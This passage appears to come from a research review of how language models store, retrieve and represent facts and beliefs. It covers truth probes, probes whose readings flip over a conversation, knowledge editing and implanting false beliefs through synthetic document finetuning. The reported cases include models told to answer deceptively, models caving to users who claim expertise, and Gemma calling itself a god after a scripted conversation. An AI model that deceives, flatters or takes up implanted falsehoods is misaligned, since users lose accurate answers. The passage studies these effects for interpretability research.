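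They first looked for a small set of directions in the activation vectors that determines which colour a model gives as its answer. Copying the values along those directions from one text into another should also carry over the colour. For example, copying them from a text where Anna believes the cup is green should make the model answer "green" when asked what Anna thinks.

The directions Steele and colleagues found for questions about belief worked almost as well for questions about reality, with 87–95% of the effect across three model families. The reverse was also true. The models therefore seem to represent a believed colour and a real colour in the same format, which the researchers call a value slot.

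The researchers found that activations at the end of the question determine which colour the model fetches. They took a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, and copied a small part of its activations into the end of a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. In every case, the model instead answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. It never gave the colour from the other text, so the copied part changed which answer the model fetched but didn't supply the answer itself. A separate set of directions had the same effect for the real colour.

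The models also rely on these directions in ordinary use. When the researchers removed the relevant direction from an otherwise unaltered run of OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

In this example, the model's activations hold both colours before the question selects between them, so each is a stored answer. It is less clear whether a belief is stored when the text does not state it. If Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see someone repaint it red, the model has to infer that she thinks it is blue. In passages where two people painted the cup and the observer saw only one of them, changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. This shows that the answer depends on what the observer saw, but it does not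 show when the model works the answer out. Steele and colleagues draw on earlier work by Prakash and colleagues, who found that when a model gets the question, it looks back at what the character saw. On that account, an inferred belief is an assembled answer, although the model then represents it in much the same way as a stated one.

In the one model that Steele and colleagues tested, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. That result alone could wrongly suggest that the model uses this information to keep the two apart, because changing the value slot affected both kinds of answer alike, and the choice between them depended on activations at the question. The texts were short and followed a few templates, so a longer story with several characters could work differently.

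### Several partial answers to one question

Facts learned in training aren't stated in the context, so the model can't look them up there. As the previous section described, a model adds many associations to a subject's vector as it processes the name, and the question determines which of them it uses. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examined how this selection happens, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model.

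Because the final vector is a sum of what each layer adds, researchers can convert each contribution separately into scores for possible next words. Chughtai and colleagues did this for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found four kinds of contribution:

- Some attention heads read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome.
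- Some read mainly from the rest of the question and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Some do both.
- The small networks that work on each position separately also raise the scores of many countries.

"Italy" gets the highest score because it is the only word that all of these raise. Suppose, for illustration, that the subject adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the request for a country adds 1.5 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". With the subject alone, "Italy" and "Rome" would tie. With both, "Italy" gets 3.5 points, "Rome" 2 and "Spain" 1.5, which gives "Italy" 74% of the probability shared among the three.

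Each part alone is often too crude to determine the answer. In a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, a head that reads from his name still raised the score of "basketball". Other heads raised the scores of countries regardless of which landmark or person the prompt named, though Chughtai and colleagues suspect that this is less true in larger models.

"Italy" still counts as a stored answer, since the weights link it to the Colosseum. But to retrieve it, the model adds up several incomplete signals, some of which depend on the prompt's wording. A prompt that ends "The Colosseum is in" favours countries less than one that asks for a country, so the model could answer "Rome" without any change in what it has stored. This also suggests one way a model could answer a question about a subject it barely knows. If the subject's name contributes little, the request for a country will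 still favour some countries over others, and the model may give one of those.

The prompts were short. The researchers used only facts where the correct word was among the model's ten most likely, so the results describe how recall works when it succeeds and don't measure how often it does.

### Two-step questions

To answer the question "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?", a model has to retrieve his age (86) and then the element with that number (radon). Few texts are likely to state the combined fact, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model constructed it when asked.

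Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested whether models could answer questions of this kind without writing out any reasoning. The questions linked facts that rarely appear together and had many possible answers, so a model could gain little by guessing common answers.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
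| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model was at or near chance. The service that ran Gemini 3 Pro had no setting to turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The model may still have sometimes reasoned without the service showing it.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that included the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46% and 18%. The numbers contained no useful information, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute after reading the question. The extra positions would help little if the model only had to read out a stored answer.

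Models do better when they can retrieve the facts independently of each other. In all 128 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both correctly added uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can look up those two numbers at the same time, whereas it can't look up element 86 until it has Tesla's age at death.

#### Where the second step gets its starting point

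Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, examined how the first answer reaches the second step. For a question about the head of state of the country someone is a citizen of, Shi replaced the activation at the end of the phrase describing the country with one from a neutral sentence that named it, such as "This is about Japan". On questions that two models rarely answered correctly unaided, this replacement raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26% when made in the early or middle layers. Accuracy was 22–34% when the question itself named the country. The same replacement in late layers did not help, because the second step had already begun.

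This also explains why a model may be able to state a new fact but not use it. Shi trained three models on changed facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan. The models could nearly always state the new fact, but they correctly answered only about 30% of two-step questions that depended on it. With the original facts, they had correctly answered 51–54% of the same questions. A quarter to a half of their wrong answers repeated the new fact, such as "Japan" when asked for the head of state of the person's country. When Shi put Qwen2.5-7B's usual activation for the new country into its middle layers, its accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

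Training had therefore given the models a stored answer to one question that they could not use to answer others. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a related limit. Models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in extra training, but could sometimes combine one invented fact with one they already knew.

#### When the second fact is out of reach

A model sometimes knows both facts needed for a two-step question and still fails to answer it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on invented facts and on some two-step questions. It learned to answer new two-step questions, but only if a training question had already used the second fact as its second step; seeing that fact on its own was not enough.

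The lower layers found the intermediate answer correctly in both cases. But when the model learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers retrieved it, and the upper layers learned only to turn the result into a word. A two-step question needs the upper layers to retrieve the second fact. Sharing weights between the lower and upper halves let the model apply its lower layers a second time, which largely solved the problem. This fits Biran and colleagues' success in copying later vectors back into earlier layers.

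Models can learn to take more steps, but this can require many more training examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models that looked up the intermediate answers one after another in successive layers. On the larger of two sets of invented facts, three-step questions took ten times as many training examples as two-step ones, and four-step questions took a hundred times as many. Ordinary text may provide few such examples. In a 2026 part of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series, models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens barely learned to answer two-step questions about birth years.

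Models also don't always find the intermediate answers first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions of two to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They copied activations into another prompt to see which names the model would then produce. For four-step questions in Llama, the final answer could appear at the end of the question from about layer 4, while the first intermediate answer appeared at the subject's name only from about layer 6. They found no such reversal for two-step questions. They propose that a question's words trigger plausible answers early, before the model has worked through the chain, and that later layers select among them. A correct answer to a question with many steps is therefore weak evidence that the model took every step.

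#### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

Greenblatt also put the facts Claude Opus 4.5 needed into tables in the prompt. With the question and tables repeated, the model correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of the four-step questions. When it had to recall the facts, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered 31% of the two-step questions correctly.

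This is probably because attention can reach a table from any layer, so the model can look something up and use the result for another lookup a few layers later. A fact in the weights is available only at the layers where training stored it. Experiments with boxes and beakers may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would combine facts it learned in training, such as those about Istanbul's geology and past earthquakes. A model that fails to combine those facts from memory might succeed if they were in the prompt, but its answer would then be weaker evidence of any estimate it had before.

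## Truth probes and how their readings change with context

The last two sections covered probes for particular facts, such as a date or the colour of a cup. Other researchers have looked more generally at whether models internally classify each statement they process as true or false. If models do, researchers could use a probe to compare these classifications with the models' outputs. The comparison might show that a model that repeats a popular misconception has internally classified it as false.

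Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, plausibly argue that a model needs some notion of whether a statement is true in order to predict what follows it. For example, a claim that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while a claim that the Earth orbits the sun may be followed by a discussion of other planets.

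When a truth probe detects a verdict at the end of a statement, the model may have constructed that verdict while processing the statement rather than retrieved a stored answer, because the statement itself can prompt the model to assess whether it is true.

### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not rely on patterns specific to the topics it was trained on. Its average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. The first model, given a few labelled examples and asked to judge the statements itself, was right only about 54% of the time.

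A model could write something it classes as false without intending to deceive, because it writes one token at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few correct endings remain. GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is the second largest.

This probe learned from labels that people had supplied, which limits it to statements whose truth people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then looked for a direction in the activations that gives the two texts probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) of being true, with

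p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) = 1

A probe could satisfy this condition by always answering 0.5, so they added a second term that rewards confidence. The full quantity to minimize, averaged over all the questions, is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the first pair is better.

Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that the probe had found something separate from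 the model's answers.

### Other properties that pass for truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated both methods on a model with 33 billion weights and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In the last layer, probes like Azaria and Mitchell's correctly classified 82.6% of un-negated scientific facts but only 40.8% of negated ones. After the researchers added the un-negated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to 52.6%.

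CCS did no better. Its probes satisfied the consistency condition almost perfectly, but their accuracy was 50–57%. The minimum is 50%, because the method is scored under whichever labelling of its two groups works better. The last-layer probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving an average of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to statements with one.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data would not remove the problem. Researchers can label a statement only if they are sure whether it is true, and most such statements are also widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore do well on the labeled statements. It would also satisfy the consistency condition, because the probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is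 always 1.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain an even number of words, a probe can give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect score. The CCS condition therefore can't explain why a probe would find truth instead of some other property.

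Farquhar and colleagues showed this in practice with film reviews. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly and classified the reviews no better than chance. When the prompt included an opinion of the review from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. They expect future methods of this kind to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

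Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them to buy shares. For a probe's reading to count as the model's belief, the model has to use the information that the probe reads.

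### What later probes have fixed

The problem with negation depends largely on which layer the probe reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes labeled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. By the middle layers, they classified both affirmative and negated statements well.

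In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failure by separating two directions, one that indicates truth in any sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains a negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the negation-sensitive direction dominates in early layers and fades later. At layer 7 it accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for the general direction. The two were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied.

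These probes work on simple facts even when nobody has asked the model to judge them. That is some evidence that models evaluate claims as they read, like people who make judgments on-line. The evidence is weaker for claims that take several steps to check. A probe trained on statements about how many of five listed cities were in Germany scored 0.82 on such statements, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five.

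Asking a model whether a statement is correct also changes the direction that a truth probe finds. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statements and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new probes' directions were almost unrelated to those of the old ones. A probe trained on plain statements may therefore misread the model's verdict when someone asks for one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether one probe can cover different kinds of truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, at detecting when the model changed an answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data, including these cases,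 worked on all of them, so a general direction exists, but finding it required examples of each kind of falsehood.

The model may not use that general direction. When the researchers pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along it, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones fell. Pushing along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth raised that preference. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions, which favors the specific directions.

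### Sensitivity to nearby sentences

If a probe measures belief, its reading should change when the text gives relevant evidence and stay the same when it doesn't. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by putting premises before a claim. One claim was that New York's shortest period of daylight comes in December, and its premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there.

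For one probe on Llama 2 7B, premises that supported a claim raised the average reading from 50% to 78%, and premises that contradicted it lowered the reading to 24%. But unrelated premises changed the reading about 90% as much as relevant ones. Training probes on texts with premises reduced this error but did not eliminate it. The researchers also found no layer where a probe was accurate and unaffected by premises, so they could not isolate the model's assessment of the claim alone.

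The direction seems to take part in inference. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for a premise towards "false" in a larger Llama 2 model, the reading for a claim that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for why context affects probe readings. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In the paper's simplified model, a truth direction arises because it lets the model rely more on facts learned in training when the preceding text is truthful. Such a direction could partly track the kind of text the model is continuing.

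### Verdicts that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked the readings of truth probes over whole conversations, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and made "yes" the correct answer to half of them. For each question, they supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply and recorded the activations at that word. This let them probe the model's representation of either answer, including one it would not have given.

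They summarized the results with a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score for an answer, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe mostly classes wrong answers as factual.

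In the first test, the user declared "opposite day" in a short conversation and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. The readings of a probe trained without any conversation then reversed on new science questions. The probe may have been tracking which answer was appropriate, which is normally also the true one.

Training a new probe only on the reversed replies would not settle this. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to answer incorrectly and found that probes could still predict the models' replies. They take this as a sign that the factual information survives. But if a model gives the wrong answer nearly every time, a probe trained on those replies could be detecting either the truth or the planned reply. Lampinen and colleagues instead trained their probe on ordinary and opposite-day contexts together,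 always labelling the true answer as factual, so that the probe could not succeed by tracking the planned reply.

They then gave Gemma two conversations that it had not written, as if it had taken part in them. In one, an assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed positive throughout. The margin for questions about the topic under discussion became negative in both conversations, even with the improved probe. Gemma's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

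| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on counting "no" as the correct answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). Some philosophers would dispute that answer. The chakras conversation mostly avoids this problem. The margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change.

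Text presented as fiction changed Gemma's probe readings much less than the conversations did. A story in its context about a civilization inside the sun barely moved the readings, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them more.

In another script, where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with a turn in which the model criticizes its earlier replies, the margin recovered much of the way but stayed negative.

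The effect of changing activations can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along one direction, at the token before the answer, made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, the same push made Gemma more likely to say no to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made Gemma more likely to say yes to questions about consciousness. So an intervention tested in one long conversation may not have the same effect in another.

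### Changes in stated beliefs and actions

Models' stated opinions also change over a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed sides in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts, it changed sides in 72.7% of cases.

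Reading had a smaller effect. Models answered 51 political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about political figures. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 looked up material itself, it changed only 1.7% of its answers, perhaps because research tools collect short excerpts instead of whole books.

Some of these changes are probably sampling noise. GPT-5 began on the conservative side of 21.6% of the political questions. Reading conservative texts raised that share by 7.2 points, and reading progressive texts lowered it by 1.4 points. Both shifts are well below 13.5%, so many of the individual changes cancelled out. Noise is less likely to explain the debate results, where GPT-5's ratings moved an average of 29.2 points on a 100-point scale away from the side it started on.

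Geng and colleagues also tested actions, for example by having a model choose a restaurant instead of asking its opinion of veganism. After the debates, GPT-5's actions changed sides in 40.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 40.0%. Claude's actions changed more often than its stated opinions did.

Geng and colleagues tested whether specific arguments caused the changes by hiding the sentences most relevant to each political question. In this smaller test, conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers, both in full and with 200 of these sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But the 200 relevant sentences on their own also changed 90% of the answers, so either kind of content seems to have been enough.

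### A changed belief, a role or a faulty probe

One explanation for these reversals is that the model's belief changed, though only within one instance, since the weights stay the same. Such a change can be reasonable when the context contains good evidence. But this explanation fits the argument between two copies poorly, because both speakers have the same arguments in their context, yet the probe's reading changes with the speaker.

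Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role. This explanation fits the argument well, and also fits the weak effect of stories and the partial recovery after the model criticized itself. It could also explain much of the change in debates, where Geng and colleagues assigned each model a side. When they asked a model again, its context contained several rounds of its own arguments for that side. If it then picked a restaurant that matched the side, it may just have been continuing the role.

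The third possibility is that the probe never measured belief. The probe is unlikely to have failed completely, because it still classified general facts correctly in the same conversations. But it could be reading something like "the answer this assistant would stand by", which matches the truth on general facts but not on chakras. Lampinen and colleagues recorded activations only after the answer had appeared, so they could not test whether the model uses what the probe reads.

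Ying and colleagues told a model to play a dishonest person, then counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on this test, and one that tracked whether a statement suited the role would score near 1. Their probes for ordinary truth scored close to 0.5, so they tracked neither consistently.

The role explanation and the faulty-probe explanation can both be right. While the model plays a believer in chakras, its activations might contain both the role's answer, which the probe reads, and the model's original verdict, which the probe misses. Steele and colleagues found something similar in a model that kept both a cup's real colour and the colour Anna believed it to be. To look for the original verdict, researchers could collect many conversations in which an assistant defends false claims, label the answers by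 their truth, train a probe on them, and test it on a conversation about a new topic. If the probe recovered the verdict, they could alter it and see whether that changes what a sceptic who joins the conversation says next.

Asking the model to drop the role is a weaker test. If the model then gives its original answer about chakras, it may have kept that answer throughout or constructed it again from the weights once the role ended.

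A better behavioural test would use a task that depends on the disputed claim but falls outside the role. After the chakras conversation, an experimenter could ask the model to correct the errors in a medical leaflet that includes claims about chakras, and make the same request in fresh conversations. If the model corrected those claims equally often in both cases, that would support the role explanation. If it left them in only after the chakras conversation, the change would have spread beyond the role, as expected if its belief had changed. The experimenter would have to make clear that the role had ended, since a model still playing a believer would also leave the claims in.

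## Training interventions: changing a fact and testing what follows

Most of the experiments so far left the model's weights unchanged. Researchers can also change one fact a model has learned and see which of its other answers change. Suppose a model has learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and someone changes this to Paris. If the model keeps one record of the tower's location and uses it whenever location matters, its answers about the tower's country and the currency a visitor needs should change too. If it has separate associations between the tower and Seattle, Washington State and the dollar, only some of these answers should change.

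### Editing one fact in the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which also uses the Space Needle example. To find where the model recalls a fact, they corrupted the subject's name and then restored individual activations, as Choe and colleagues later did. The activations that best recovered the fact were mostly in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

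ROME treats a matrix W in one of these networks as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the average activation at the end of "Space Needle" over a set of short texts. The value v is a vector chosen to make the model answer "Paris". ROME then finds a new matrix W′ that satisfies

W′k = v

while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more likely than the old one almost every time with the original wording and 96.4% of the time with paraphrases. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text in which he worked with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine.

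A paraphrased question about an edited fact still tests only that fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested what should follow from it. One of the edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The evaluation included only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

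| What the test checks | Example | Accuracy of GPT-2 after ROME edits |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's siblings now include Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | 37.9% |
| Descriptions that lead to the subject | The siblings of Paisley Park Records' founder now include Nicholas | 37.7% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother has not changed | 37.6% |

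Edits carried over much better to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", where accuracy was at least 86.8% for every model and method.

The last row of the table shows that the edited models lost most of the facts that should have stayed the same, so the edits did a lot of damage. Cohen and colleagues also examined samples of 200 wrong answers from three models edited with ROME. Only 20.5–27% of these were the old answer, and in the rest the model declined to answer or wrote something else. If the models had still had intact, separate records of the consequences, they would have given the old answer more often. The results are therefore better evidence about ROME than about how the models had stored the consequences.

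The models could often work out the consequences when the new fact was in their context. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

An edit may also work without replacing the original record. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used the same restoration test to find the layers where each of 652 facts seemed to be stored in GPT-J, then edited the facts at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the test's result for that fact and layer raised this only to 94.8%. ROME could change an answer by editing layers where the fact did not seem to be stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model had stored the original.

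### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in one direction during ordinary training and fail to use it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When the training text put the description before the name, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training text put the name first and the model was then shown the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, because they all kept the same order.

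Something similar happens with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This comparison is less controlled because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Models can easily reverse a fact when it is stated in the prompt.

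If a model stored "A is B" as one item, it could use that item to answer questions about either A or B. The reversal curse suggests that the model instead learns a one-way link from a cue to an answer. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, since the associations that the model adds at "Tom Cruise" don't help when the prompt contains only "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), trains models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed version. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%.

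These fixes may just teach the model a second link, in the reverse direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* by training Gemma 3 4B to restore words hidden in sentences. This training raised the model's accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. But accuracy was 0% when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The model had to practise predicting that name from the other half of the fact.

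The model's activations for a fact and for its reversed version were also far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. This is weaker evidence of separate storage, because the comparison used activations from just before two different answers, and those activations could differ even if both answers came from one stored record.

### When the model has the fact but cannot retrieve it

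A model can store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated this case from a missing fact in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They first trained one copy of a small model on invented capitals in five formats, such as questions and commands, and another copy on the same facts as plain statements only. They then trained both copies identically on new capitals, all written as "The capital of X is Y".

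Both copies could complete that sentence for over 99% of the new facts. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", a format neither copy had seen in training, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second never was. The earlier practice helped even when it used wrong capitals (63.9% correct) or currencies instead of capitals (90.0% correct), so the first copy had learned something about responding to formats in general.

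The second copy did have the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its activation just before the answer with one from the sentence it had trained on, accuracy on the list format rose from 0% to 96.3%. A paraphrase test would have classed these answers as wording-dependent, although the model had stored them and only failed to retrieve them from one of the wordings. An edit could fail to spread for the same reason. The reversal curse probably needs a further explanation, because the models in that experiment were trained on other invented facts in both orders and still could not reverse the rest.

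### Training on documents that assert a false fact

Newer experiments change beliefs by imitating ordinary training. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough test of the resulting beliefs. The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, including background and consequences. They generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

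They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- events before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

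For comparison, the researchers also tried to implant the claims with persuasive system prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer weight-editing method. They defined *belief depth* as how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They measured it by how broadly the model applies the claim, how well the claim withstands challenges, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of knowledge from the original training.

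### How far an implanted claim spreads

One implanted claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the claim carried over to related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one, and ambiguous replies did not count.

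Both the documents and the system prompts usually led the model to use the false claim in such tasks, unless the claim was egregiously false. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. Results for events after the training data ended are less informative, because the model often favoured the false version even before the intervention.

This is much wider than the spread of ROME's edits, but it doesn't show that the model stores one record of the claim and derives the rest from it. The documents described the claim's consequences as well as the claim, so a model trained on text about maintaining hot ovens could have learned a separate association for that subject.

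An experiment with more and less varied documents supports this possibility. The researchers kept the number of texts at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description. The model trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the others, but used the claim much less in related tasks. Repeating the claim was enough to give the model a stored answer, but the wider effects depended on more varied text. Variety could have taught the model the claim's consequences one by one, or made a single record easier to retrieve, as varied biographies did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

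A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), shows that a model can pass these tests without having the claim in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt that stated the fact. They then prompted the model with a false fact it had never trained on. A reply counted as belief if it relied on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

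On simple questions, the rate of belief was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because it usually cited the prompt as its source when its answer agreed with a fact. On questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates, the trained model used most kinds of new fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about only the fact being tested.

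The model had learned to accept facts from that part of the prompt in general, but its weights contained no record of the new fact, so it must have worked out the consequences after reading the fact. Broad generalization could therefore come from a stored record that the model consults when asked, a set of separately learned consequences, or a fact that is only in the context.

To tell whether a model stores an answer or constructs it at query time, an experimenter would have to change the underlying facts without mentioning the answer, as in the example of moving Mozart's death to 1785. For the Istanbul forecast, they could write documents that describe the nearby fault as much less active than geologists think it is, and remove every statement about the city's future risk. They would also need to check that the model could use the new information in other answers about the risk, because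 Shi's models often could not do this with a changed fact.

### Implanted claims under challenge

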